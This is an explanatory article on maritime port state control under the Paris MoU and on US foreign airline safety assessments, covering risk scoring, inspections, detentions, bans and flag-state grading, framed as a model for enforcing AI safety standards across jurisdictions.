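# Port state control and airspace access conditions as ways to enforce safety rules, and their use for AI

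## Why visited countries check foreign ships and airlines, and their right to refuse entry

Port state control is a country's inspection of foreign ships visiting its ports. Inspectors board a ship to check that it meets international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions, and can keep it in port until the owner fixes serious faults. Similarly, the United States and the European Union restrict foreign airlines when the airlines or their home regulators fall short of international safety standards. Both practices are access conditions, rules that let a foreign ship, airline, product or service in only if it meets a stated standard. Access conditions interest people who work on AI governance because AI poses a similar problem of how to enforce a safety standard on operators that another government regulates.

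### Who answers for a ship or an aircraft

A ship takes its nationality from the country that registers it, called the flag state. The United Nations (1982) Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each country set its own conditions for registration but requires, without defining it, a "genuine link" between the country and the ship. The flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, with rare exceptions. On paper, it must ensure that its ships follow generally accepted international rules, inspect them periodically, stop them from sailing when they are unfit, and investigate violations wherever they happen.

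Governments negotiate most of those rules in the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and must also enforce them. In a resolution of 3 December 2025, the IMO assembly reaffirmed that a ship's flag state, the state whose flag it flies, is primarily responsible for controlling it (IMO, 2025). A flag state may authorise a recognised organisation, usually a classification society, to survey ships and issue certificates in its name.

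A flag state may have little reason to be strict. Registration brings in fees, even from ships that never call at the country's own ports, and an owner who finds one registry too demanding can move to another and take the fees along. The harm from a badly kept ship falls instead on its crew and the coasts it passes. Registries that accept foreign-owned ships on easy terms are called flags of convenience, and Wikipedia describes port state control as a reaction to the failure of flag states, especially those of this kind. Registries can differ in how far they give in to these incentives, but the formal remedy open to other governments is weak because it relies on the flag state itself. Under Article 94 of the Law of the Sea Convention, a state with clear grounds to think that a flag state has neglected a ship may report the facts to that flag state, which must then investigate.

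Airlines are in a similar position. Under the 1944 *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (the Chicago Convention), an aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country issues or validates its airworthiness certificate and its crew's licences. The treaty also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, which adopts the minimum standards for those certificates and licences. When countries supervise their airlines poorly, the usual reason seems to be a lack of capacity more than a wish for fees. When American officials first assessed foreign aviation authorities, they found that some had no airworthiness inspectors, some had no aviation regulations or handbooks, and some lacked the expertise to certify and supervise an airline.

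### The accidents that started it

On 16 March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an oil tanker flying the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany, broke into three and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. *History • Mission*, a page on the German shipping administration's Deutsche Flagge website, attributes the accident to a steering gear breakdown, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and deficient safety management on board. A diligent flag state ought to catch most of these problems. That was Liberia's responsibility, but the oil polluted the French coast.

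Two weeks before the spill, on 2 March 1978, several European authorities had signed a memorandum in The Hague, mainly about enforcing an International Labour Organization (ILO) convention on living and working conditions aboard ship. According to the Paris MoU's own history, that memorandum was about to take effect when the tanker grounded, and the public outcry pushed governments towards a wider agreement that also covered safety of life and pollution. Ministers met in December 1980, and on 26 January 1982 fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, which took effect on 1 July. Inspectors at first checked ships against seven conventions (Paris MoU, 2022). The agreement now has 27 member authorities, covering most of coastal Europe and Canada, with Russia suspended. IMO's *Port State Control* lists nine such regimes around the world.

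The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing a way to assess foreign aviation authorities after a major accident involving a foreign carrier in New York in 1990, according to an FAA order on the subject. Until then, the United States had trusted other countries to supervise their own airlines. *Increased Oversight of Foreign Carriers Needed* (1992), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, explained that the Department of Transportation accepted an airline's home licence as evidence that it could operate safely, in effect presuming that every signatory of the Chicago Convention complied with the convention.

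The FAA announced its new programme at a congressional hearing in June 1991, started visiting countries that August, and formally established it as the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) a year later. By November 1992 it had assessed 15 countries, and nine of them had failed. The FAA had chosen countries where a new airline had applied to fly to the United States, so the sample was not random and came from Central and South America, Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific Rim. Even so, nine failures out of 15 were enough to discredit the old presumption.

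### The four parts of an access condition

Both systems have the same basic structure. Countries agree on a standard, and someone determines whether a ship or an authority meets it. A bad finding affects access, and lost access can be regained.

| Part | Ships under the Paris MoU | Airlines under IASA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | IMO and ILO conventions | ICAO standards on crew licences, operations and airworthiness |
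| Finding | An inspector's report on the ship | The FAA's assessment of the home authority |
| Consequence | Detention in port; after repeated detentions, refusal of access to the region's ports | No new services; existing ones frozen at their current level |
| Way back in | Repairs; after a refusal of access, a waiting period and further conditions | The authority corrects its failings and the FAA rates it again |

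Agreement on the standard comes first because it leaves governments little ground to complain that another country is imposing its own laws on their ships. When inspectors in Rotterdam detain a ship, its flag state has usually signed the convention they are applying.

Inspectors must have no stake in what they find. The *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, as since amended, bars them from having a commercial interest in the port or the ship and from working for the bodies that issue ships' certificates. Authorities must also share their findings quickly. In January 1992 Canada suspended the Boeing 727 operations of a Mexican airline, TAESA, as an immediate threat to safety, and told the FAA, which took two and a half months to alert its field offices. In the meantime, GAO reported, the airline had four serious safety incidents in the United States, including a takeoff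 that barely cleared the treetops.

Detention puts pressure on the owner, who can order the repair, because a detained ship earns nothing and the owner also pays for the inspection. The owner may appeal, but the ship stays detained in the meantime. The possibility of readmission keeps that pressure useful, because an owner whose ship could never return would have little reason to spend money on it and every reason to send it to another part of the world.

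### The right to set conditions for entering a port

A country's power over its ports comes from its sovereignty. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, harbour works count as part of the coast, and waters landward of the coastal baseline are internal waters, over which the state is sovereign much as it is over land. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles offshore, but no comparable general right to enter a port. This sovereignty has limits, according to a legal manual of the Sri Lanka Navy, because customary law also gives coastal states duties to promote navigation and trade.

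Two articles of the convention assume that states can set conditions for entry to their ports. Under Article 25(2), a state may take the necessary steps to prevent a ship bound for its port from breaching those conditions, even while the ship is still in the territorial sea. Under Article 211(3), a state that makes anti-pollution requirements a condition of entry must publicise them and notify the competent international organisation. The same paragraph covers groups of states that adopt identical conditions. A ship passing through one member's waters must say, if asked, whether it is going on to a port in the same region and whether it meets the entry requirements there.

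Both articles recognise an existing power to set conditions rather than creating one. A statement on UNCLOS Debate, a site about American accession to the Law of the Sea Convention, urged the US Senate to declare that both articles recognise longstanding rights. It noted that the United States had since 1996 required ships to exchange their ballast water at sea before entering the Great Lakes. The timing of the Paris MoU supports this reading, since it took effect five months before governments concluded the convention and twelve years before the convention came into force in November 1994.

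A country has more freedom to set rules for ships entering its ports than for ships only passing through its waters. Under Article 21(2), a coastal state may not apply its own rules on design, construction, manning or equipment to ships in innocent passage, unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. The articles on port entry contain no such limit. A country could therefore set stricter requirements for visiting ships than the IMO does, and the ballast rule is an example of a country setting its own condition. Members of the Paris MoU have kept that freedom, but they have agreed to enforce a common list of conventions together.

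Once a ship has come into port voluntarily, the port state acquires further powers under the part of the United Nations convention that deals with pollution:

- Under Article 218 it may investigate and prosecute an illegal discharge that took place on the high seas, far outside its own waters. If the discharge was in another country's waters, it generally needs a request from that country, the flag state or a state that suffered damage, unless the pollution has reached or threatens its own waters.
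- Under Article 219, when it has established that a ship breaks international seaworthiness rules and so threatens the marine environment, it must as far as practicable stop the ship from sailing, except to the nearest suitable repair yard. This one is a duty as well as a power.
- Article 226 is a limit. In pollution investigations, officials must begin with the ship's certificates and records. They may look further only if there are clear grounds for believing that the ship does not match its papers, if the papers cannot settle a suspected violation, or if valid papers are missing.

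A port state also may not discriminate against the ships of any country "in form or in fact", and it is liable for loss caused by measures that are unlawful or go further than the available information justified. If the flag state brings its own case within six months over a violation outside the territorial sea, the other state must stop its proceedings, unless the coastal state suffered major damage or the flag state has repeatedly neglected its duty to enforce. The pollution provisions do not apply to warships or other government ships on non-commercial service.

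All of this concerns pollution. For lifeboats, fire doors, crew qualifications and other matters, inspectors rely on control clauses in the technical conventions, in which each party agrees that other parties may check its ships in port. The conventions on safety of life at sea (SOLAS), pollution (MARPOL) and seafarers' training (STCW) contain such clauses, as do the treaties on tonnage measurement, anti-fouling paint and ballast water. The Paris MoU is an administrative agreement in which maritime authorities promise to use their existing powers in the same way and share the results. It adds no new powers, and each country gives effect to it in domestic law. Britain, for instance, published draft guidance in March 2026 on new port state control regulations that implement it.

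### Ships whose governments never signed

A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that join it, so owners might try to avoid the conventions by registering their ships in a country that has not joined. To prevent this, the conventions require parties to give ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than they give one another's. RISK4SEA's *Ships of Non-Parties* reproduces the passage of the IMO's inspection procedures that lists the rule's sources, including Article 5(4) of MARPOL, Article X(5) of STCW and the 1988 protocol to SOLAS. For example, according to Ship Inspection, many states have not joined Annex VI of MARPOL, which covers air pollution, but their ships must still meet its requirements to pass inspection in the ports of states that have joined.

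In practice such a ship carries no certificate under the convention, so the inspector must judge whether it is as safe and clean as the convention requires. An owner whose ship stays outside the treaty may therefore face a closer inspection.

Under the IMO's *Procedures for Port State Control, 2017*, port states should apply only provisions that are in force and that they have accepted themselves. (The IMO has since replaced that edition with revised procedures, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as Maritime Cyprus reported.) A port state therefore has to accept a rule before enforcing it, but the flag state's consent matters much less. This may be the most attractive feature of the maritime rules for anyone hoping to copy the system. A group of countries with ports that shipowners need can apply a standard to visiting ships whose governments refused it, without claiming any authority over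 those governments. They can't apply it to ships that don't call at their ports.

### The right to keep an airline out

Aviation law gives the visited country more control over entry than maritime law does. Under Article 1 of the Chicago Convention, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Scheduled airlines have no equivalent of ships' right of innocent passage. Under Article 6, they may not fly over or into another country without its special permission, and they must keep to the terms of that permission. Article 5 in principle exempts charter and other non-scheduled flights from needing prior permission, though the state where they pick up or set down paying traffic may impose conditions.

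Article 33 of the convention also requires states to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by an aircraft's country of registration, but only if the requirements for issuing them are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. GAO therefore concluded in 1992 that the FAA was free to inspect airlines from countries that fell below those standards far more thoroughly than it was doing.

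Under Article 38, a state that finds an ICAO standard impracticable, or considers different rules necessary, may depart from the standard if it notifies ICAO, which informs all other members. But notification does not restore recognition of the state's certificates under Article 33. An aircraft or crew member whose certificate records a failure to meet the international standard may fly internationally only with the permission of each country entered. A government can therefore lawfully run a lower standard at home, but it cannot make other countries accept it.

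Most permissions for scheduled services come through bilateral air service agreements, which have their own safety clauses. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* quotes the model agreement that the United States uses. Under its safety clause, either government may ask for consultations about the other's safety standards for crews, aircraft and airline operations. If the other government does not correct a problem within a reasonable time, the first may withhold, suspend, limit or revoke the permissions of the other country's airlines, and it may act before any consultation when the danger is immediate. A separate clause covers an individual airline that breaks the host country's laws. Because the safety clause applies to failures by the other government, the United States can turn away a well-run airline whose regulator is poor.

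### Judging on arrival and permission beforehand

The main legal difference between the two systems is timing. A merchant ship normally sails to a port without asking the port state to approve its flag state first, and inspectors judge the ship once it arrives. The port state must find something wrong before it can act, and it has a new chance to do so each time a ship calls. A scheduled airline needs permission before its first flight, so the government can question the authority that supervises the airline's whole fleet before granting access.

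Assessing a country's aviation authority takes far fewer inspectors than checking its airlines' flights. GAO counted about 300 foreign airlines from 94 countries with licences to fly to the United States in September 1992, and those using large aircraft together averaged some 900 flights a day. About 2 percent of the FAA's 2,500 field inspectors, or roughly fifty people, worked on foreign carriers. They could not have examined 900 flights a day in any depth, but a small team can assess a country's aviation authority in about a week.

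The contrast between ships and airlines is not absolute. A ship that has been refused access is much like an unlicensed airline, shut out until its owner meets the conditions for return, and officials may also check an aircraft's documents when it lands. Governments also find it easier to withhold prior permission than to take it away. When nine countries failed their first assessments, the United States turned down new applications from their airlines but generally let those that already had licences keep flying. FAA officials told GAO that these carriers had established safety records and that grounding them for their governments' failings would be unfair. They also said they had to consider how foreign governments might retaliate against American airlines.

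## Inspecting, detaining and banning ships

Suppose a 14-year-old bulk carrier is heading for Antwerp. Belgian inspectors can't search every foreign ship, so before this one docks, a database has already rated its risk and determined whether they must board it. The inspectors follow the Paris MoU procedure, which the European Union made binding on its members through *Directive 2009/16/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024), an amendment to that directive entered into force in January 2025, but member states have until 6 July 2027 to put it into national law, so some of the rules below will change in 2027.

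### Notice of arrival

Ports get 24 hours' notice of a ship's expected arrival under a separate EU directive. Ships due for the most thorough kind of inspection also had to give the authorities 72 hours' notice, until the Paris MoU abolished the requirement. The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024) drops it too, on the grounds that it burdened operators and added nothing to what authorities could already see in THETIS, the shared inspection database.

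The pilot who guides a ship into port must immediately tell the authorities about any apparent fault that could endanger the ship or the environment, and such a report can be reason enough for an inspection.

### How the database scores a ship

The database gives every ship a ship risk profile of high, standard or low risk and recalculates it daily. A ship with five or more points is high risk. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* lists the current points, and an annex to the amended directive lists the new ones.

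| Factor | Points now | Points from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger ship, bulk carrier, or oil, gas or chemical tanker | 2 | 1 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 | 1 |
| Flag state with a poor detention record | 2, or 1 in the mildest Black List band | 2 |
| Recognised organisation with low or very low performance | 1 | 1 |
| Company with low or very low performance | 2 | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 | 1 |
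| More than six deficiencies in one inspection in the past 36 months | none | 1 |
| More than two pollution-related deficiencies in one inspection in the past 36 months | none | 1 |

The bulk carrier bound for Antwerp scores 2 points for its type and 1 for its age. If its company, its recognised organisation and its own record add nothing, its risk class depends on its flag. The Paris MoU grades flag states every year on a White, Grey or Black List by how often inspectors detain their ships, and divides the Black List into bands of risk. Tanzania, Comoros and Cameroon are in the worst band of the latest list, and Belize, Vanuatu and Viet Nam are in the "medium to high" band. Any of these flags adds 2 points, which brings the ship to 5 and makes it high risk. Palau and Togo are in the mildest band and add 1, which leaves the ship at 4 and standard risk. A White List flag such as Malta's adds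 nothing, so the ship stays at 3.

A ship with 3 points, such as an old bulk carrier, may be standard or low risk, because the low risk class doesn't depend on points. A ship of any type or age can be low risk if it meets all of the following conditions. Its flag must be on the White List and have undergone an IMO audit. The company and the recognised organisation must both have a high performance rating, and the EU must recognise the organisation. In the past 36 months, inspectors must have boarded the ship at least once, found no more than five deficiencies in any one inspection, and not detained it. A new container ship with no points is therefore standard risk if its company's rating is only medium.

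Under the 2027 rules the same bulk carrier, with a flag on the new low performance list, scores 1 for type, 1 for age and 2 for flag, for a total of 4, and is no longer high risk. One inspection that found more than six deficiencies would bring it back to 5. The European Parliament and Council said the revision was meant to give environmental performance more weight, since the old profile dated from before 2009 and had other priorities. In effect, the new points depend less on ship type and more on what inspectors have found aboard. The amended annex still calls for "greater emphasis" on ship type, although type now earns the same single point as age.

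I think the detention figures support the smaller weight given to ship type. In 2025, inspectors detained gas carriers in 1.4 percent of inspections and oil tankers in 2.7 percent, although both types get points. General cargo ships get none, but inspectors detained them in 6.8 percent of inspections. The points for type probably reflect how much damage an accident to a tanker or passenger ship could do, and they are a poor guide to which ships are badly maintained. Bulk carriers are the main exception, since they get points and inspectors detained them in 5.4 percent of inspections.

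The old points still apply for now. After its May committee meeting, the Paris MoU (2026) reported that it was working to start matching changes on the same date as the EU's, so that inspectors in Norway, Canada and Britain would score ships the same way as those in the EU.

### When inspectors have to go aboard

The risk class determines how long a ship can go between inspections.

| Risk class | Inspectors may board after | Inspectors must board after |
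|---|---|---|
| High | 5 months | 6 months |
| Standard | 10 months | 12 months |
| Low | 24 months | 36 months |

An inspection anywhere in the region restarts the interval before a ship's next one. If Spanish inspectors boarded the bulk carrier in March, Belgian inspectors will normally not inspect it in June, whatever its class. A ship is Priority I if inspectors must board it and Priority II if they may.

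Some events require an inspection no matter how recently the ship was last inspected. Inspectors must board a ship if it has collided or run aground on its way to port, if its classification society has suspended it for safety reasons, if another member has reported it, or if they cannot identify it in the database. After other events, such as a complaint from the crew or trouble with a dangerous cargo, inspectors decide whether to board.

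Countries don't have to inspect every Priority I ship, because traffic doesn't match staffing. Each country has an annual share of the region's inspections. Under the amended directive, a country may miss up to 10 percent of the Priority I ships that call at its ports. A country that receives more Priority I ships than its total share of inspections may miss up to 40 percent, provided it carries out as many inspections as its share requires. Inspectors may also postpone an inspection for up to 15 days if they, or colleagues in another port who have agreed to take it on, can do it within that time. If a ship calls only at night, or too briefly for a proper inspection, the inspection doesn't count as missed as long as the authority records the reason. A busy port could hardly work without these allowances, but they mean that any single Priority I ship may leave without being inspected.

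### Three depths of inspection

Every visit includes at least an initial inspection. According to *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations*, from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (2025), the inspector checks the ship's certificates and documents, confirms that the crew has fixed any faults outstanding from the last inspection, and walks through the ship: bridge, deck, engine room, accommodation, galley, steering gear and, where accessible, the cargo holds. The amended directive lists 56 kinds of document to check where they apply, from the tonnage certificate to the garbage record book.

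If the inspector finds clear grounds for believing that the ship, its equipment or its crew falls substantially short of a convention, a more detailed inspection follows. Missing or invalid certificates count as clear grounds. The Paris MoU's annex on inspection types (2016) directs inspectors to examine in depth the area that raised the suspicion, along with others picked at random from a list that includes fire safety, structural condition, alarms and living conditions. The random selection seems sensible to me, since a crew that knows its radio certificate has expired can't predict what else the inspector will check.

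The expanded inspection covers a set list of risk areas whether or not anything looks wrong. It applies to high-risk ships, and to passenger ships, bulk carriers and tankers more than 12 years old. Under the amended directive, at least two inspectors should carry it out where possible. The ship must stay in port under British rules until they have finished.

The bulk carrier in the example therefore faces an expanded inspection even with a White List flag, because of its type and age. A bad flag makes these inspections more frequent. The ship must have one every six months with a flag from the worst bands, and every 12 months with a White List flag, or every 36 if it qualifies as low risk. When the new points move the badly flagged ship into the standard class, its inspections will be just as thorough but may be half as frequent.

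### The test for detention

If the inspectors in Antwerp find that several fire doors won't close and the emergency fire pump won't start, they must decide whether the faults are "clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment", the Paris MoU's test for detention. They use their professional judgement, guided by a written instruction, and may consider the faults individually or together. If the faults meet the test, the ship may not sail until the crew or a contractor has removed the hazard. When only one activity is dangerous, such as unloading with a damaged crane, inspectors can stop that activity instead of detaining the ship.

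Lesser deficiencies don't have to delay the ship for long. Inspectors try to get everything fixed in port, but if that is impossible, they may let the ship sail to another port for repairs.

The authority won't issue a detention order for accidental damage, such as damage from heavy seas on the way in, provided that the master or owner reported it before entering port or immediately after it happened, notified the flag state or the recognised organisation, and is making satisfactory repairs. The ship still has to be safe before it leaves, but the owner avoids a detention on its record. Without this exception, owners would have a reason to hide accidental damage.

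A ship may be in such poor condition that a full inspection would waste the inspectors' time. They can then record serious faults in several areas, detain the ship and suspend the inspection until the owner has brought the ship up to the conventions' standards. This prevents the owner from relying on the inspectors for a free list of repairs.

The authority must immediately send its inspection report to the flag state and notify the recognised organisation where appropriate. For breaches of the Maritime Labour Convention, which covers seafarers' working and living conditions, it also informs shipowners' and seafarers' organisations in the port state.

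### Repair, payment and appeal

In the simplest case, the crew repairs the doors and the pump, the inspectors return to check them, and the ship sails. Some repairs need a shipyard, however, and the port may not have one. The authority may then let the ship sail to the nearest suitable yard under conditions set out in the Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* (2020):

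- The yard must normally be able to start work within seven days of the ship's arrival.
- The flag state or its recognised organisation must confirm that the ship may make the voyage and provide certificates for that one trip.
- The company or master must show written confirmation of a repair contract, or of the supply of equipment.
- The ship sails without doing any business on the way. Cargo already aboard may exceptionally stay there if that is safe, so the grain need not all come off in Antwerp.
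- Authorities at the repair port must report the ship's arrival to those who detained it.

The last condition matters because once a detained ship leaves port, the detention no longer puts pressure on its owner, and the detaining authority can no longer see what happens to the ship. The yard may be outside the region, although according to the procedure, ports in the region are better able to follow the reporting rules.

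The ship stays detained until the owner pays for the inspection or gives a sufficient guarantee of payment. In Britain, the fee also covers any return visit to check repairs.

Appeals follow the law of the detaining country, and the authority must tell the master about the right to appeal. An appeal doesn't free the ship, so repairing it will usually get it released sooner. Owners can also seek compensation for undue detention or delay, but they must prove that the detention was unjustified.

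Appealing a detention can still be worthwhile after the ship has left, because the detention stays in the risk calculation for 36 months and can count towards a ban. If an authority withdraws a detention that contributed to a ban, it must immediately inform the country that imposed the ban.

### How a ship gets banned

A ban, formally a refusal of access, closes every port and anchorage in the region to the ship, apart from those of its own flag state. The three grounds for a ban are being detained too often, sailing in breach of a detention order (which inspectors call jumping detention), and failing to go to the repair yard the ship's owner had agreed to. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 45 bans from 2023 to 2025.

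| Ground | Bans, 2023–2025 | Minimum length now | Minimum length from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated detentions | 33 | 3 months, then 12, then 24 | Same |
| Failing to call at the agreed repair yard | 11 | None, but the ship must pass a re-inspection | 12 months |
| Jumping detention | 1 | None, but the ship must pass a re-inspection | 12 months |

Three detentions are enough to ban a ship if they fall within 36 months for a Black List flag, or 24 months for a Grey List flag. White List ships have been exempt from this ground for a ban, but in 2027 the amended directive will extend the 24-month rule to ships from flags on the high performance list, which replaces the White List. I expect few such ships to be detained three times in two years, but the change is still worth having because a ship with repeated detentions will no longer avoid a ban just because its flag has a good record.

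If this is the bulk carrier's third detention in the period, the authority tells the master in writing that a ban is coming. The owner must still make the repairs and can't avoid them by accepting the ban. The ban takes effect when the ship leaves port, so it doesn't trap an unsafe ship in harbour. Quickly changing the ship's registry doesn't help the owner, because the authority goes by the flag the ship was flying at its latest detention. If a member learns that a banned ship has a new name or company, it must alert the country that imposed the ban, which then tells the other members.

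After three months, a company that wants its ship readmitted must ask the banning country to lift the ban and supply a statement that the ship complies fully with the conventions. The statement must come from the flag state's own administration rather than a recognised organisation, so a flag state that may have neglected the ship for years has to vouch for its condition. The classification society must also certify the ship and show that a surveyor went aboard. Under the 2020 procedure, inspectors then carry out an expanded inspection at the company's expense before the ban is lifted. Under the amended directive, the expanded inspection instead takes place at the ship's next call in the region, and the flag state must prove that its surveyor has visited the ship.

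A second ban lasts at least 12 months. Any detention after that leads to a third ban, regardless of how much time has passed or which flag the ship now flies. The ship can return after 24 months only if it has a White List flag, certificates from an organisation that a Paris MoU member recognises, and a company with a high performance rating. To meet these conditions, a typical ship under a third ban would have to change its registry and its manager, and perhaps its classification society. A ship that doesn't meet them is banned permanently, as is one that returns and is detained again.

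The new 12-month minimum ban for ships that fail to go to the agreed repair yard or leave port while detained also seems justified. Until now, a ship that did either could in principle return as soon as it passed a re-inspection, while a ship that had been detained three times but whose owner had obeyed every order had to wait at least three months. If a ship is banned on both grounds, the amended directive adds 12 months to the ban for repeated detentions.

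A banned ship may still enter a particular port in an emergency, to reduce the risk of pollution, or to have its faults repaired. The owner or master must first satisfy the authority there that the ship can enter safely.

### What inspectors found in 2025

Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found at least one deficiency in 9,879 of them, or 60 percent. They detained the ship in 688 inspections, or 4.18 percent, up from 4.03 percent in 2024. The detention rate remains well above its level before the pandemic. Members also issued 19 bans, more than in any of the previous five years.

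Inspectors recorded 51,797 deficiencies altogether. The largest groups were:

- fire safety, with 16.8 percent
- the ship's structure, machinery and electrical systems, with 11.6 percent
- health protection, medical care and welfare for the crew, with 10.1 percent
- life-saving equipment, with 9.3 percent
- safety of navigation, with 7.6 percent.

The most common entry, at 4.5 percent, concerned the International Safety Management Code, which requires companies to run a safety management system. Fire doors came next at 3.1 percent. Most faults don't lead to detention. Inspectors classed 4,744 as serious enough for it, or about seven for every detained ship, so the typical detention seems to follow from several serious faults rather than one.

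The Paris MoU (2026) saw no significant shift towards any one area that would explain the rising detention rate. However, deficiencies in ballast water management rose 65 percent, from 965 in 2024 to 1,591 in 2025. They are only 3 percent of all deficiencies, but they will matter more from 2027, when ships start to receive risk points for pollution-related deficiencies.

General cargo ships accounted for a quarter of the inspections and 41 percent of the detentions. Container ships were detained in 2 percent of their inspections, less than a third of the rate for general cargo ships.

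Bans are much rarer than detentions. In 2023–2025 there were about 2,000 detentions and 45 bans. Bans also fall heavily on a few small registries. Ships registered in Cameroon were inspected only 138 times but received six bans, while Panama's were inspected 5,731 times and received seven. Both bans on Liberian ships were for failing to reach a repair yard. For most owners, then, the immediate threat is a few days or weeks of lost earnings, and a ban is unlikely unless the ship keeps failing inspections.

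The detention rate of 4.18 percent is the share of inspections that ended in detention, not the share of ships in the region that are unsafe. Inspectors boarded about 14,500 different ships in 2025, some of them more than once, so they detained at most 4.7 percent of the ships they boarded. They chose those ships partly because the ships looked risky, which should push the rate above the true figure for all visiting ships. But the rate leaves out ships that pass through the region's waters without calling at a port.

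The same caution applies to comparisons with other regions. The Tokyo MoU, which covers much of Asia and the Pacific, and the Black Sea MoU also report detentions as a percentage of inspections. But a higher rate in one region could mean that its visiting ships are worse, that its inspectors are stricter, or that they target suspect ships more narrowly. To separate these explanations, I would compare ships of the same type, age and flag across regions, and preferably the same ships. Regional averages can't separate them, so I wouldn't use those averages to rank regions by how safe their shipping is.

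### The shared database

The THETIS system, run by the European Maritime Safety Agency, lets 27 authorities act almost as one. EU countries must enter a ship's actual arrival and departure times in it within three hours, while Britain allows its ports 72 hours. Inspectors' reports go in as soon as they are complete. An official then has 72 hours to validate each report for publication. Where feasible, this official should be someone who wasn't on the inspection team.

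From these records the database calculates each ship's risk profile, lists the ships due for inspection and works out how many inspections each country owes. It also rates shipping companies on the deficiencies and detentions across their fleets. The bulk carrier's detention in Antwerp would therefore also count against its company. If the company's rating falls to low, every ship it manages gets 2 more risk points, so one neglected ship could help bring inspectors aboard its sister ships more often.

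Anyone can look up a ship's inspection results on the Paris MoU's website or download the full dataset, so a cargo owner or insurer can check a ship's record before using or insuring it. When a member bans a ship, it also sends copies of the ban letter to the US Coast Guard and the secretariats of five other regional agreements, including the Tokyo and Black Sea MoUs. The ban doesn't bind the recipients, but they then know to look out for the ship.

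The yearly lists of flag states also come from the database. Each inspection of the bulk carrier therefore counts towards the record of the country that registered it, which affects the risk points of every other ship under the same flag.

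## Grading flag states and the bodies that certify ships

Each summer the Paris MoU grades each flag state using three years of inspection results. The current grades use results from 2023 to 2025 and, according to the Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List*, are valid from 1 July 2026 to 6 July 2027. A grade depends only on the number of inspections of ships under that flag and the number of those inspections that ended in detention. An inspection that finds twenty minor deficiencies therefore counts the same as one that finds none, provided neither ship is detained.

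### The formula

Ranking countries by their plain detention rates would be unreliable, because a country with few inspections can look very good or very bad by luck. The Paris MoU instead tests whether a country's record differs from a fixed yardstick by more than chance would explain. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives two limits:

Black to grey limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

Grey to white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

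N is the number of inspections over the three years, which must be at least 30. The yardstick p is 7 percent, the detention rate that the Paris MoU's committee allows, so Np is the number of detentions a flag would have at that rate. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically differs from Np by chance. Multiplying it by z = 1.645 gives 95 percent certainty, and the 0.5 is a standard correction for counting in whole numbers. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the Black List, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the White List, and the rest go on the Grey List.

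Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections. Seven percent of that is 401 detentions, and a margin of about 32 on either side sets the limits at 369 and 433. Inspectors detained Panamanian ships 338 times, 31 below the lower limit, so Panama is on the White List. Ships from Comoros had 254 inspections. Seven percent of that is about 18 detentions, and the upper limit is 25. Inspectors detained them 59 times, so Comoros is on the Black List.

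The test assumes that inspections are independent draws from a fleet, which is only roughly true because inspectors choose risky ships more often and may board the same bad ship several times. A few terrible ships can therefore make a registry's fleet look worse than it is overall.

### The excess factor

Within each list, the Paris MoU ranks flags by an excess factor, which measures how far a flag is from the limits. For a Black List flag, the Paris MoU recalculates the limit as the yardstick rises in steps of 3 percentage points. A flag exactly at the limit for 7 percent has a factor of 1, a flag at the limit for 10 percent has a factor of 2, and so on. Comoros had 59 detentions. Its limit is about 50.8 detentions at 16 percent (factor 4) and just over 59 at 19 percent (factor 5), so its factor is 4.99.

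White List flags are measured against successively lower yardsticks, 4 percent and then 1 percent, so their factors are normally negative. Panama has a factor of −0.19, and the Cayman Islands has −1.95, with no detentions in 299 inspections. Grey flags fall between 0 and 1. For Black List flags, the factor also sets the risk band: medium from 1 to 2, medium to high from 2 to 3, high from 3 to 4, and very high from 4 upwards. Cameroon has the worst factor, 7.14, after 44 detentions in 138 inspections.

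### The lists for 2023–2025

The Paris MoU graded 40 flags White, 19 Grey and 10 Black. The split has hardly changed in a decade. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Approves New Performance Lists* (2015) lists 43 White, 19 Grey and 10 Black flags for 2014.

Most ships that inspectors board fly a White List flag. Black List flags accounted for about 5 percent of inspections in the three years but 20 percent of detentions. Inspectors detained Black List ships in roughly one inspection out of six, compared with about one in 31 for White List ships. The grades separate groups of ships with very different records, at least at the two ends.

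The grades cover only ships that visit the region. Sierra Leone is Grey in Europe, with 10 detentions in 172 inspections. In Asia and the Pacific, where it had 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections, the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* puts it in the lowest of three grades. The published limits there fit the same formula and the same 7 percent, so a difference in method doesn't explain the gap. Vanuatu does better in Asia, where it has a medium grade, than in Europe, where it is Black. To assess a registry's whole fleet, an owner or insurer would need to look at several regions.

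Governments also disagree about who should get a grade. Bermuda, Gibraltar and the Isle of Man are listed separately from the United Kingdom. In the Council of the European Union's *57th session of the Port State Control Committee of the Paris MoU* (2024), a working paper for EU governments, Spain entered a reservation because the statistics give dependent territories the same status as flag states. This matters legally in the EU because a 2010 Commission regulation relies on the figures the Paris MoU adopts.

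### Recognised organisations

The Paris MoU grades recognised organisations too, using the same formula with a yardstick of 2 percent, steps of 1 point, and a minimum of 60 inspections. A detention counts against an organisation only if the inspector holds the organisation responsible for at least one of the serious deficiencies, which happened in 0.43 percent of inspections in 2025.

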